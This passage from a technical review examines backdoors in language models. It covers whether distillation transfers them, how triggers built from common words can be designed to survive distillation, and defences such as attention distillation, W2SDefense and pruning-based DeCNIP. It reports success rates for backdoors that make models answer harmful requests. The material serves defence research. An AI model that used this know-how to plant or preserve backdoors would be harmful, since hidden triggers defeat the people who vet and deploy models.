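| BadNet | A rare word | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | Any one of several triggers | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | Several triggers together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | A phrase about the year | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | A mention of OpenAI | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
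| RLHF-poisoned | "SUDO" at the end of the prompt | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Every student had an ASR below 6%. Adding the trigger raised the share of harmful answers by at most three percentage points, and in three of the six students the share did not rise. De Muri and colleagues found that the trigger words were either absent from Alpaca's instructions or appeared in only about 1% of them.

Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with an ASR between 10% and 37%. The MTBA trigger added only about five points in the teacher, so there was little for the student to pick up. The RLHF-poisoned model is much better evidence, because its trigger added 81 points in the teacher and less than one in the student. The student was also much less likely than the teacher to answer harmful requests without the trigger. It had already had safety training before distillation, and learning to imitate answers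 to general instructions apparently did little to undo that.

### Stronger teachers and rare triggers

Two later studies used teachers whose backdoors nearly always worked, but their results differ for rare triggers. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to refuse any request containing "tq". The teachers refused at least 96% of these requests. The team distilled them into smaller models on 3,000 prompts, then compared the students' refusal rate for "tq" with their rate for six other two-letter strings. When no distillation prompt contained "tq", the rates differed by less than half a percentage point in every family.

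Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, also planted refusal backdoors in teachers, then distilled them on 3,000 open questions. They compared training students on the teachers' text with training them to match the teachers' probabilities. The table shows the percentage of prompts containing a trigger that the students refused. The rare-trigger columns average the results for "BadMagic" and two five-digit numbers. The last column is for a trigger made of words common in the distillation data.

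| Student | Teacher's base model | Rare triggers, before distillation | Rare triggers, text | Rare triggers, probabilities | Common-word trigger, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same | 1.2 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Larger | 0.7 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | Same | 4.8 | 2.3 | 43.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Larger | 4.0 | 1.2 | 22.2 | 56.5 |

Training students on text passed on almost none of the backdoor. Even with the common-word trigger, they refused at most 3% of the time. Training students to match probabilities passed on part of the backdoor for every kind of trigger. These students refused far less often without the trigger, so the refusals did not come from a general tendency to refuse.

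The two studies may disagree because they scored refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if it began with the exact sentence the attacker had chosen. Mansurov and colleagues first tried a similar rule, which gave an ASR of 0% for every student, including one that refused 85.5% of the time according to a language-model judge. Their students had learned to refuse but used different wording from the attacker's. The students in the first study could also have produced reworded refusals that weren't counted.

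De Muri and colleagues did use a judge, and still found almost no transfer of rare triggers when students matched the teacher's probabilities. But most of their backdoors worked poorly even before distillation, and their students had to overcome safety training to show any effect, whereas chat models refuse readily. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their tests only once, so their exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a defender who matches probabilities can't assume that a rare trigger will be lost.

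### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues warn that their first results could create a false sense of security, because none of the attackers in those tests had planned for distillation. They then tested triggers made of several words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely appear together. In the main tests, the student showed the attacker's behaviour on up to about 60% of triggered requests.

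The parts of such a trigger affect the teacher even when they appear alone. Suppose the teacher's score for the attacker's behaviour is normally −9, and each of two common words adds 5. If a score s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), the behaviour has a probability of 0.01% with neither word, 1.8% with one and 73% with both. Someone who reads the teacher's answers will rarely notice anything. But a student that learns to match the teacher's probabilities is trained on the increase every time either word occurs, so it learns both effects, and they add up when the words appear together.

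To check this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any part of the trigger, then gradually put them back. The more they restored, the more of the backdoor passed to the student. Most of the transfer came from instructions with only one of the trigger words.

They tested several pairs of models on Alpaca with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model answer harmful requests, and the other made it reply in French. Each cell shows the percentage of responses in which the student showed the backdoor behaviour, first without the trigger and then with it.

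| Teacher and student | Harmful answers | French answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9 / 23.9 | 1.9 / 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3 / 63.3 | 1.7 / 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B | 5.1 / 25.3 | 1.9 / 62.8 |
| Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B | 21.1 / 20.7 | 3.3 / 68.6 |

The French results are the clearest, because students of clean teachers almost never replied in French. The harmful answers are harder to interpret. In the first pair, a student of a clean teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests, so the backdoor accounts for perhaps 14 of the 23.9 points. The Mistral student became less safe in general but did not respond to the trigger. With the Llama-3 models, the backdoor for harmful answers transferred much more strongly when the attacker had planned for three public datasets and the user distilled on one of them, a set of real ChatGPT conversations.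 The student then had an ASR of 59.9% and a false trigger rate of 6.4%.

Text classifiers had shown the same weakness earlier. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, report that over 80% of a backdoor's effect can transfer if the attacker chooses the trigger with distillation in mind, but that triggers fixed in advance transferred poorly. They assume the attacker knows which dataset and type of architecture the user will choose, which is a stronger assumption than De Muri and colleagues make.

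### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher told to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining answers may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

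The original experiments found this only when teacher and student came from the same base model. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues explained it by the shared starting weights. A simplified version of the argument begins with a teacher and a student that both start from weights θ_0, and supposes that fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On the distillation prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

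Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The formula also suggests that a backdoor would not transfer if it sits in neurons that are completely silent on the distillation prompts, at least while the changes are small. That part of Δ has no effect on the outputs for those prompts, so it adds nothing to JΔ and the step has no overlap with it. A backdoor that slightly alters ordinary outputs could still transfer.

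Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student through distillation. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B model to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, then distilled it into a fresh copy of the same base model using only lists of numbers. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names. The three students did so on 23.5% overall, with individual rates from 15.0% to 38.8%, and never on prompts with men's names or no name.

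The team trained those students to match the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 lists. Training on plain text instead took 4.5 million lists, and the effect peaked at 17.0%. In the probability tests, the team also took two steps that an ordinary defender would have no reason to take. It trained only the attention weights, which strengthens transfer, and kept only the half of the data most typical of the teacher.

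Shared starting weights help pass a trait from teacher to student, but Tang and colleagues found that they are not necessary. They trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by a teacher and compared them with control students. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data both differed, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to less than one percentage point.

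When students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Removing the animal's name from the training text did not prevent this, because the student was still trained on the teacher's probability for that name at each position. Transfer dropped sharply when the team left animal names out of a version of the loss.

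The effect can also be fragile. In Nief and colleagues' tests, it largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing, and vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank correction. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Most of this research concerns simple preferences, so it is better evidence of how information can leak than of how often a backdoor will transfer.

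### Choosing the loss, the prompts and the student

Training on text is the safer choice. It passed on practically none of the backdoors in Mansurov and colleagues' tests, and in *Beyond Owls* it needed about 50 times as much data as matching probabilities did. Students trained this way may lose little skill. When Mansurov and colleagues distilled teachers that they had trained on a science exam, both methods raised the students' average score by 4.8 points. If a defender does match probabilities, a low temperature looks safer, based on the experiments on memorised data. Matching internal features is riskier still, at least in image models. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distilled an image classifier this way, and the student kept a backdoor designed to survive further training.

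Training a student on a suspect teacher's text is only safe if the prompts don't contain the trigger. Sumit and colleagues added "tq" to the end of 150 of their 3,000 prompts and had the backdoored teachers answer them. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities then refused at least 95% of prompts that ended in "tq", while a Qwen student trained only on the text refused 62%. When 60 prompts ended in "tq" instead of 150, the Qwen students did not learn to tell it from other strings.

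Such a dataset would not be safe even with a clean teacher. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well when the attacker, rather than a teacher, supplied the refusals to the same prompts. A defender should therefore take prompts from a source that an attacker can't influence, although even these may mention the trigger if it is an ordinary topic.

Avoiding well-known datasets gives only partial protection against common-word triggers, because a word that is common in one English dataset is often common in others. De Muri and colleagues chose a trigger for Alpaca and then distilled on other data. On programming tasks, the student still replied in French to 50.2% of triggered prompts, compared with between 10% and 14% on real conversations and mathematics.

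A student from a different base model is usually a better choice than one from the suspect model's own base. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests, smaller students with a different base inherited less than those that shared the teacher's base, although their size may also have played a part. In *Beyond Owls*, a skill that passed between copies of one model did not pass to a model from another company. But the Mistral student that replied in French had a Llama teacher, so an unrelated student can still inherit a backdoor through the teacher's output probabilities.

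Testing the student with a known trigger can also mislead. Sumit and colleagues' Gemma teachers often refused when "tq" was in the middle of a prompt, even though they were trained with it only at the end. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time when it was at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. A tester who tried only the middle would have concluded that distillation had mostly removed the backdoor.

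### What the student keeps

How much capability is lost depends mainly on the student. In the test with six Llama-2 teachers, five of the students scored 0.45 or 0.46 on the MMLU exam, matching their teachers and nearly identical to the clean base model's 0.46, so distillation had added nothing that this exam could measure. The RLHF-poisoned teacher scored only 0.38, and its student avoided the backdoor but copied the loss of ability, also scoring 0.38.

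Smaller students lose more accuracy on MMLU. Sumit and colleagues distilled teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters, which averaged 0.55 to 0.64 depending on the family and backdoor, into students of 0.5 to 1 billion, which averaged 0.37 to 0.46. Random guessing scores 0.25. The Gemma students scored the same whether or not their prompts contained triggers, so the loss came from their size, not the backdoor. Scores fell less in De Muri and colleagues' Llama-3 pairs, from about 0.66 for the 8-billion-parameter teachers to about 0.60 for the 3-billion-parameter students.

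To keep all of the suspect model's abilities, a defender needs a clean student that is about as capable. A defender who has one could often use it directly or fine-tune it on ordinary data instead of distilling. Distillation is most useful when the suspect model has a specialised skill that clean models lack and the defender has prompts for that skill but no good answers. For example, a company might have thousands of its own legal questions and a suspect model that answers them well.

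The prompts must then cover everything the company wants to keep. If they never exercise a skill, no term of the loss depends on it, so it disappears, just as a backdoor should. Adding more varied prompts would preserve more of the teacher's skills, but each addition also makes it more likely that the prompts include the trigger or part of it.

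## Correcting a suspect model with a clean teacher

A defender can also reverse the roles in distillation by making the suspect model the student and training it to match a teacher that the defender believes is clean. The model starts from its existing weights and keeps most of its skills, but the training has to remove any backdoor already in it.

The usual distillation loss does little to correct a backdoored student, because on prompts without the trigger the student already answers much as a clean teacher would. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid this problem by training on triggered prompts, but they first need a detector to identify the trigger. Trigger-agnostic versions match the two models' internal features, which can differ even when the answers agree.

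### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, developed the approach for image classifiers. It needs no outside model:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on a small set of clean images. The copy becomes the teacher.
2. Train the original on the same images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

These maps have nothing to do with the attention heads of a transformer. Each one is a heat map of where in the image a layer is most active. If F_i is the grid of activations from channel i (one filter's output), the map is

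A(F) = Σ_i |F_i|²

If two channels have activations of 1 and 3 at some position, the map's value there is 10, and most of it comes from the stronger channel. The student minimises

L_CE + β Σ_l ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖₂ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖₂ ‖₂

where L_CE is the classification error, T and S mark the teacher and the student, l runs over three groups of layers, and β sets the strength of the matching. Dividing each map by its length means that only its pattern counts.

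The table averages six attacks, five on small photographs and one on traffic signs. The defender had 5% of the clean training data.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 7.2% | 80.8% |

With only 1% of the data, the average ASR after distillation was 35.9%. Li, Lyu and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

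### Why a partly cleaned teacher can help

The teacher in this method still has a backdoor, because clean fine-tuning rarely removes one completely. Against a clean-label attack, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 75.1%, but the student ended at 9.2%. Li, Lyu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens the response to the trigger and strengthens ordinary features, and that matching the teacher's attention maps strengthens both effects. They also argue that each map combines all the channels, so backdoor neurons receive a gradient even when clean images don't activate them.

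That last claim is too strong for a squared map. The derivative of |F_i|² is 2F_i, so a channel with zero activation gets no gradient from the matching, and one with a small activation gets little. Combining the channels still mattered in practice. When the team matched raw activations channel by channel, a simple patch backdoor kept an ASR of 98.4%, compared with 3.8% when they matched attention maps.

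The training may also work by damaging the student and then repairing it, much like a reset. In one test, a single pass through the data cut the ASR from 100% to 1.4% and clean accuracy from 85.9% to 47.3%. After five passes, accuracy was back to 81.6% and the ASR was 4.2%. Training for too long is risky because the student began to copy the partly cleaned teacher too closely after about 20 passes. The team recommends stopping when accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving, which a defender can check without knowing the trigger.

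A teacher can be much less capable than its student. Li, Lyu and colleagues trained five teachers from scratch on the 5% of clean data. These teachers scored only 61% to 65%, but their students scored 75% to 79%, with an ASR below 5%. A fine-tuned copy was a better teacher, since its student scored 81%.

Later image studies are less favourable. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method leaves a non-negligible ASR and lowers accuracy. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) applied it to the image-processing part of a vision-language model, where the ASR fell only from 92.0% to 89.3% and the score on clean visual questions fell from 60.5 to 57.2. The study also notes that maps built from convolutional channels can't be transferred directly to the language part.

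### Splitting words to make a teacher

Ding, Niu and Yi (2025) adapted the method to BERT in *MBTSAD*. They assume the defender has 20% of the clean training data but no pre-trained weights, perhaps because the model has been pruned or its architecture changed.

To make the teacher, they fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on text with broken words. For each clean review, they produce three versions in which randomly chosen words are split in two, so that "stirring, funny" becomes "st irring, fu nny". The label stays the same. The original model then trains on the same broken text with the loss

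L_a + α·L_cls + β·L_h

where L_cls is the classification error and L_h is the squared difference between the two models' hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between layers), including the word embeddings. L_a compares attention maps as before, except that each map now adds up the squared attention shares of all the heads in a layer.

The table shows the ASR, in per cent, on SST-2 film reviews. The embedding attack changes only the trigger word's embedding. Fine-mixing, the partial reset described earlier, uses clean pre-trained weights.

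| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on split words | MBTSAD | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 89.9 | 65.0 | 33.4 | 9.7 | 15.8 |
| Layer-wise | 94.4 | 93.4 | 26.0 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| Embedding | 95.2 | 93.8 | 38.4 | 12.8 | 11.2 |

MBTSAD did about as well as Fine-mixing without the pre-trained weights, and kept slightly more clean accuracy (89–91% versus 88–89%). On IMDB reviews, however, Fine-mixing removed more of the rare-word and layer-wise backdoors.

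Most of the improvement came from the altered text. On average, clean fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 9 points, splitting the words by about another 50, and distillation by a further 20. The teacher did contribute, since the average ASR was 50% when Ding and colleagues ran the second stage with labels alone, compared with 13% for the full method. It was 24% without the attention term and 35% without the hidden states, so on this dataset the hidden states mattered more than the attention maps that gave the method its name.

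Ding and colleagues attribute the effect of splitting to unfamiliar text. The suspect model makes more errors on broken words than on other kinds of altered text, so training has more to correct and changes the model more. Another possible reason is that the model learns to ignore odd strings in general, because fragments such as "st" and "fu" look like the rare strings that these attacks use as triggers, and they appear with correct labels. Randomly inserting one made-up string, "cb", left two of the three backdoors with an ASR above 93%, but a wide variety of fragments could work better. If so, splitting would do less against a syntactic or style trigger. The study did not test this, since all three attacks used words as triggers. Ding and colleagues also set α and β separately for each attack.

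### A small teacher for a large model

Many users fine-tune large models only with LoRA, which often leaves a backdoor intact. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes W2SDefense, which uses a small clean model to correct a large suspect one.

The teacher is BERT, with 110 million parameters. The defender downloads it from an official source and trains all its weights on clean examples of the task. BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, while a model such as LLaMA3-8B uses 4,096, so the two can't be compared directly. The defender therefore adds a linear layer to the teacher before training it:

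h_T = W·h_BERT + b

where W is a table of 4,096 by 768 weights and b is a list of 4,096 constants. The teacher then stays fixed while LoRA trains the suspect model to minimise

α·L_CE + β·L_KL + γ·mean(‖h_S − h_T‖²)

L_CE is the error on the correct labels, and L_KL is the usual distillation loss on the output probabilities. The last term, the alignment loss, is the squared distance between the student's final features h_S and the teacher's.

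Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested three students on SST-2, AG's News and CR, a set of product reviews. In the main tests on SST-2 and CR, the attacker had poisoned the models on a different but related dataset. Each cell shows the ASR in per cent, first after clean LoRA training alone and then after W2SDefense.

| Task | Trigger | LLaMA3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 99.8 → 2.2 | 99.8 → 6.3 | 92.9 → 7.0 |
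| SST-2 | Inserted sentence | 99.9 → 9.8 | 90.2 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 10.9 |
| SST-2 | Syntactic | 17.3 → 15.6 | 17.4 → 14.4 | 24.6 → 17.1 |
| CR | Rare word | 100.0 → 6.2 | 100.0 → 8.3 | 86.1 → 2.9 |
| CR | Inserted sentence | 99.8 → 17.9 | 82.3 → 10.6 | 100.0 → 5.0 |
| CR | Syntactic | 21.3 → 15.8 | 17.3 → 9.0 | 22.3 → 15.8 |
| AG's News | Rare word | 83.6 → 7.1 | 98.0 → 9.3 | 98.5 → 6.8 |
| AG's News | Inserted sentence | 90.7 → 8.7 | 91.6 → 32.8 | 99.5 → 8.4 |
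| AG's News | Syntactic | 94.8 → 37.6 | 95.2 → 46.8 | 77.6 → 16.4 |

Clean accuracy after W2SDefense was between 90% and 97%, and never more than three points lower than with LoRA training alone. The defence removed most of the effect of the rare-word and inserted-sentence backdoors. The syntactic results on the two review tasks are weak evidence about the defence, because clean training had already lowered the ASR to the rate at which never-poisoned BERT models mislabel such sentences. On news topics, where such errors are much rarer, the syntactic backdoor still worked on up to 47% of inputs.

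The results did not depend on BERT. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the rare-word backdoor had an ASR below 5% on all three students. Qwen students with 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters ended with ASRs between 3% and 7%.

It is less clear who would need W2SDefense for these tasks. Never-poisoned copies of the same three large models scored between 95.9% and 96.5% on SST-2 after LoRA training, the same as the repaired models. As with merging, the defence is worth using only when the defender has no clean version of the large model, or when the suspect model has skills that the defender's data can't teach.

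### How much the teacher contributes

Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed parts of the loss in turn to see which mattered. The table shows the ASR (%) for the inserted-sentence backdoor on SST-2.

| What the student learns from | LLaMA3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 99.9 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 84.3 | 91.2 | 68.5 |
| Labels and teacher's features | 5.4 | 5.8 | 32.6 |
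| All three | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

Nearly all of the backdoor removal came from matching the student's features to the teacher's. A plausible reason is that the student's answers on clean text need little correction, while its features differ from the teacher's on almost every example because the two networks were trained separately. Matching the features therefore forces large changes throughout the student, which may remove the backdoor.

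If that is the whole explanation, the teacher's cleanness matters less than its difference from the student, and a teacher with arbitrary features might also remove the backdoor, though the student would probably lose more accuracy. The ablations don't test this, because every teacher in them was clean. Li, Lyu and colleagues tried a backdoored teacher on images, using the original model to teach its own fine-tuned copy, and the ASR fell only slightly. This result doesn't settle the question either, because the two networks were so similar that matching them would have changed little.

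The comparison with LoRA also makes clean fine-tuning look weaker than it is. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues used conventional fine-tuning, without LoRA or a teacher, the rare-word backdoor's ASR on SST-2 fell to 7.4% on LLaMA3 and 17.4% on Vicuna, close to the 2.2% and 6.3% that W2SDefense achieved. The teacher was clearly necessary only on Qwen, where the ASR was 80.7% after fine-tuning and 7.0% after W2SDefense. On the other two models, the teacher's main benefit was that it let LoRA remove the backdoor about as well as conventional fine-tuning, with less compute.

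A method with a different design also provides evidence that clean labels do little when LoRA limits the changes. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the suspect model to diverge from the original on inputs that a detector has flagged as poisoned. When they removed the part of the loss that rewards this divergence and kept only the clean labels, the attack success rate (ASR) on BERT barely changed.

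### From labels to open-ended text

BERT is a natural teacher for a classifier because both models turn a whole text into one set of features and one label. A chat model instead chooses a token at every position of its answer. A BERT sentiment classifier doesn't predict the next word, and its single set of features gives the student nothing to match at each position. The linear layer corrects the difference in size but doesn't provide these per-token targets.

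Zhao, Wu and colleagues therefore replaced BERT as the teacher with a smaller model of the student's own architecture for their two tests beyond classification. The student was Qwen2.5, and the triggers were rare characters. In the first test, the model summarised Chinese radiology reports, and the attacker wanted every triggered summary to read "no special concern needed". W2SDefense cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 95.6% to 0.2%. In the second, the model solved arithmetic word problems, and the attacker wanted the answer 0. The ASR after the defence was about 3%.

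So the approach can work on generated text, but both tests used narrow tasks with known correct answers. Both attacks also aimed for one fixed output, which is easier to disrupt than a change of tone or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Neither test shows that a small classifier can guide a model that writes open-ended text.

The closest evidence on more open-ended text comes from a method without a separate teacher. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) train suspicious attention heads to match the average pattern of the model's own safe heads, then fine-tune the model on clean examples. They tested Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on general instructions, with backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers or caused refusals. Averaged over 12 tests, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 17%. Matching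 the heads alone lowered it to 22% and fine-tuning alone to 51%, so most of the removal again came from matching internal patterns. However, the method finds the suspicious heads by observing the model as it processes a triggered input, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger but has to wait until somebody uses it.

To correct a chat model without such an input, a defender would need a small clean chat model, preferably from the same family, and clean conversations covering the skills worth keeping. The teacher would be worse than the student at most of those skills. This hardly mattered on SST-2, because the correct labels kept the student's accuracy high. Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to train on, so making a large model match a small one could weaken it much more.

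## Side-by-side results and the cost in capability

Researchers have tested pruning, merging, resetting and distillation on different models, triggers and tasks, so it is hard to compare the attack success rate (ASR) in one study with that in another. The closest thing to a common test covers only pruning and a few simpler defences. Li, Han and colleagues ran it in July 2026 on five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to compare their own method, DeCNIP, with others.

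### Five chat models and four attacks

The team planted four backdoors in each model, all meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The VPI and Sleeper attacks fine-tune the model, while BadEdit and JailbreakEdit edit its weights directly. The team added the trigger to 712 harmful prompts and counted an attack as successful only if one classifier labeled the reply unsafe and another labeled it as carrying out the request.

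The table gives averages over the 20 backdoored models. In MT-Bench, GPT-4o rates conversations from 1 to 10. HumanEval measures the share of programming problems a model solves at the first attempt. CROW is a form of fine-tuning that penalises inconsistency between a model's internal states. 4-bit quantisation stores each weight less precisely.

| Defence | ASR | MT-Bench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
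| None | 65% | 7.6 | 52% |
| Wanda pruning | 30% | 6.0 | 27% |
| PURE | 32% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Gradient head pruning | 31% | 3.8 | 16% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 52% | 7.4 | 50% |
| CROW | 45% | 7.4 | 50% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 23% | 6.7 | 32% |
| DeCNIP | 3% | 7.3 | 51% |

The three trigger-agnostic pruning methods roughly halved the attack success rate, but the models lost between half and four-fifths of their programming ability. Quantisation and CROW did little harm but left most of the backdoor working.

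These averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives the ASR, then the HumanEval score, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Wanda | PURE | Gradient heads | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82 / 11 | 21 / 4 | 21 / 1 | 28 / 0 | 54 / 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 / 49 | 37 / 2 | 59 / 1 | 50 / 12 | 53 / 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 / 46 | 26 / 44 | 14 / 20 | 13 / 23 | 2 / 43 |
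| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 / 75 | 33 / 45 | 31 / 16 | 31 / 17 | 1 / 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 / 81 | 33 / 39 | 34 / 16 | 33 / 25 | 3 / 73 |

Safety fine-tuning needs no knowledge of the trigger either, and on Gemma and Qwen3 it removed far more of the backdoor than pruning did, with a modest loss of capability. On the two Llama models, more than half of the attacks still worked after fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5, it brought the ASR down to 1%, but the model could no longer program at all. Some of that drop in ASR may be due to damage to the model, as in the ToxScreen tests.

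The comparison probably overstates DeCNIP's advantage. Li, Han and colleagues ran the rival defences themselves, and two of these, PURE and gradient pruning, were built for BERT classifiers. To adapt those two, the team retrained the chat models on a small set of harmful requests, which may account for some of the lost programming ability. The team reports no ASR for never-poisoned models, so the rate to expect without a backdoor is unknown.

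Other teams have had similar trouble with existing defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Antidote, which uses Wanda scores to pick out harmful weights and removes them in one step. On four of five model configurations, Antidote either failed to stop the backdoor or did harm, and base models without safety training could collapse entirely. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), who were also promoting a rival method, report in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* that existing defences often failed to suppress backdoors in 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models while keeping the models useful.

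### What a search for the trigger adds

DeCNIP also prunes, but it first looks for strings that act like the trigger:

1. Start with "!!!" and swap tokens, guided by gradients, until the string makes the model respond to harmful prompts much as it responds to ordinary ones.
2. Record each feed-forward neuron's mean activation on harmful prompts with the string, a_trig, and on prompts without it, a_normal.
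3. Mark a neuron if a_trig − a_normal exceeds a threshold η and the relative increase, (a_trig − a_normal) / a_normal, exceeds λ. In two of the three feed-forward matrices, also mark neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η.
4. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by 0.1.

For Llama-2, the thresholds were η = 1 for the absolute increase and λ = 0.25 for the relative increase. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 passes both tests, but one that rises from 8 to 9.5 fails the second because its relative increase is only 19%. The method did so little damage because it marked only about 0.1% of neurons.

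The gap between DeCNIP's 3% and the 30% or so that the other pruning methods left roughly indicates how much a defender may lose by not searching for the trigger. It probably overstates the loss, because the team kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the planted trigger, a threshold that a real defender could not set. The search also assumes that the attacker wants harmful compliance, so it would not look for a backdoor that inserts faulty code.

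It is also unclear what the search finds. It adapts a technique for jailbreaking ordinary chat models, and it produced gibberish strings that did not resemble the planted triggers. Some may be general jailbreaks that would also work on a clean model. But suppressing the neurons that responded to the strings also lowered the ASR of the planted triggers to about 3%, so the strings and the triggers must have relied on some of the same neurons.

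Iwahana and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal, but they skip the search. Like Huang and colleagues, they plant a second backdoor and train it away, choosing one with the same goal as the attacker's. They measured how each trigger shifts the model's activations and compared the shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts point the same way. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a rare word and a writing style. They note that this may be partly because the triggers produce similar outputs.

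### Costs that short tests miss

Many of the defences for language models were tested on classifiers, where the model only has to choose a label. A program is much easier to spoil than a label, because one wrong token can break it. If a damaged model has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake on each token, it still gets 99% of one-token answers right, but only about 5% of its 300-token programs work.

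The measured loss of capability can depend heavily on the test. After Wanda pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.9 to 7.0, while its HumanEval score fell from 49% to 2%. A third test in the same study, in which a language model judged answers to everyday instructions, was even less sensitive. After gradient head pruning, Llama-2's score on that test fell only from 70.6% to 68.7%, although its MT-Bench score had halved and it solved almost no programming problems. PURE's scores on the third test also barely changed, but 12 of the 20 are identical to those for quantisation, which suggests a copying error.

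Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU detect some damage, as the ToxScreen models' losses showed, but they also require only one token per answer. Research on pruning for efficiency gives a better idea of the damage they miss. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen and Llama models. Removing certain layers made scores on mathematical word problems and programming collapse, while summarisation scores mostly held up. The length of the answers was only part of the reason. Removing layers near the middle also made the models worse at predicting the first token of the answer to a simple sum, so the pruning had damaged their ability to do arithmetic.

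Pruning can also leave models that reason at length unable to finish their reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and gave it hard mathematics problems. At 10% sparsity, the model failed to finish reasoning in 3% of attempts. At 50%, this rose to 19%, while accuracy on the attempts it did finish fell only from 91% to 84%. At 70% sparsity, models in this family fell into repetitive loops roughly three to six times as often as unpruned ones. A short exam would not reveal this failure, and none of the defences here has been tested for it.

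### Comparing with a model that was never poisoned

Even a suitable test can mislead if the experimenter runs it only on the backdoored model. A drop in accuracy may come from removing the backdoor or from treatment that would harm any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, separate the two by training a twin with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, then applying the same defence to both. The name refers to the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the total. If Q is clean accuracy, then

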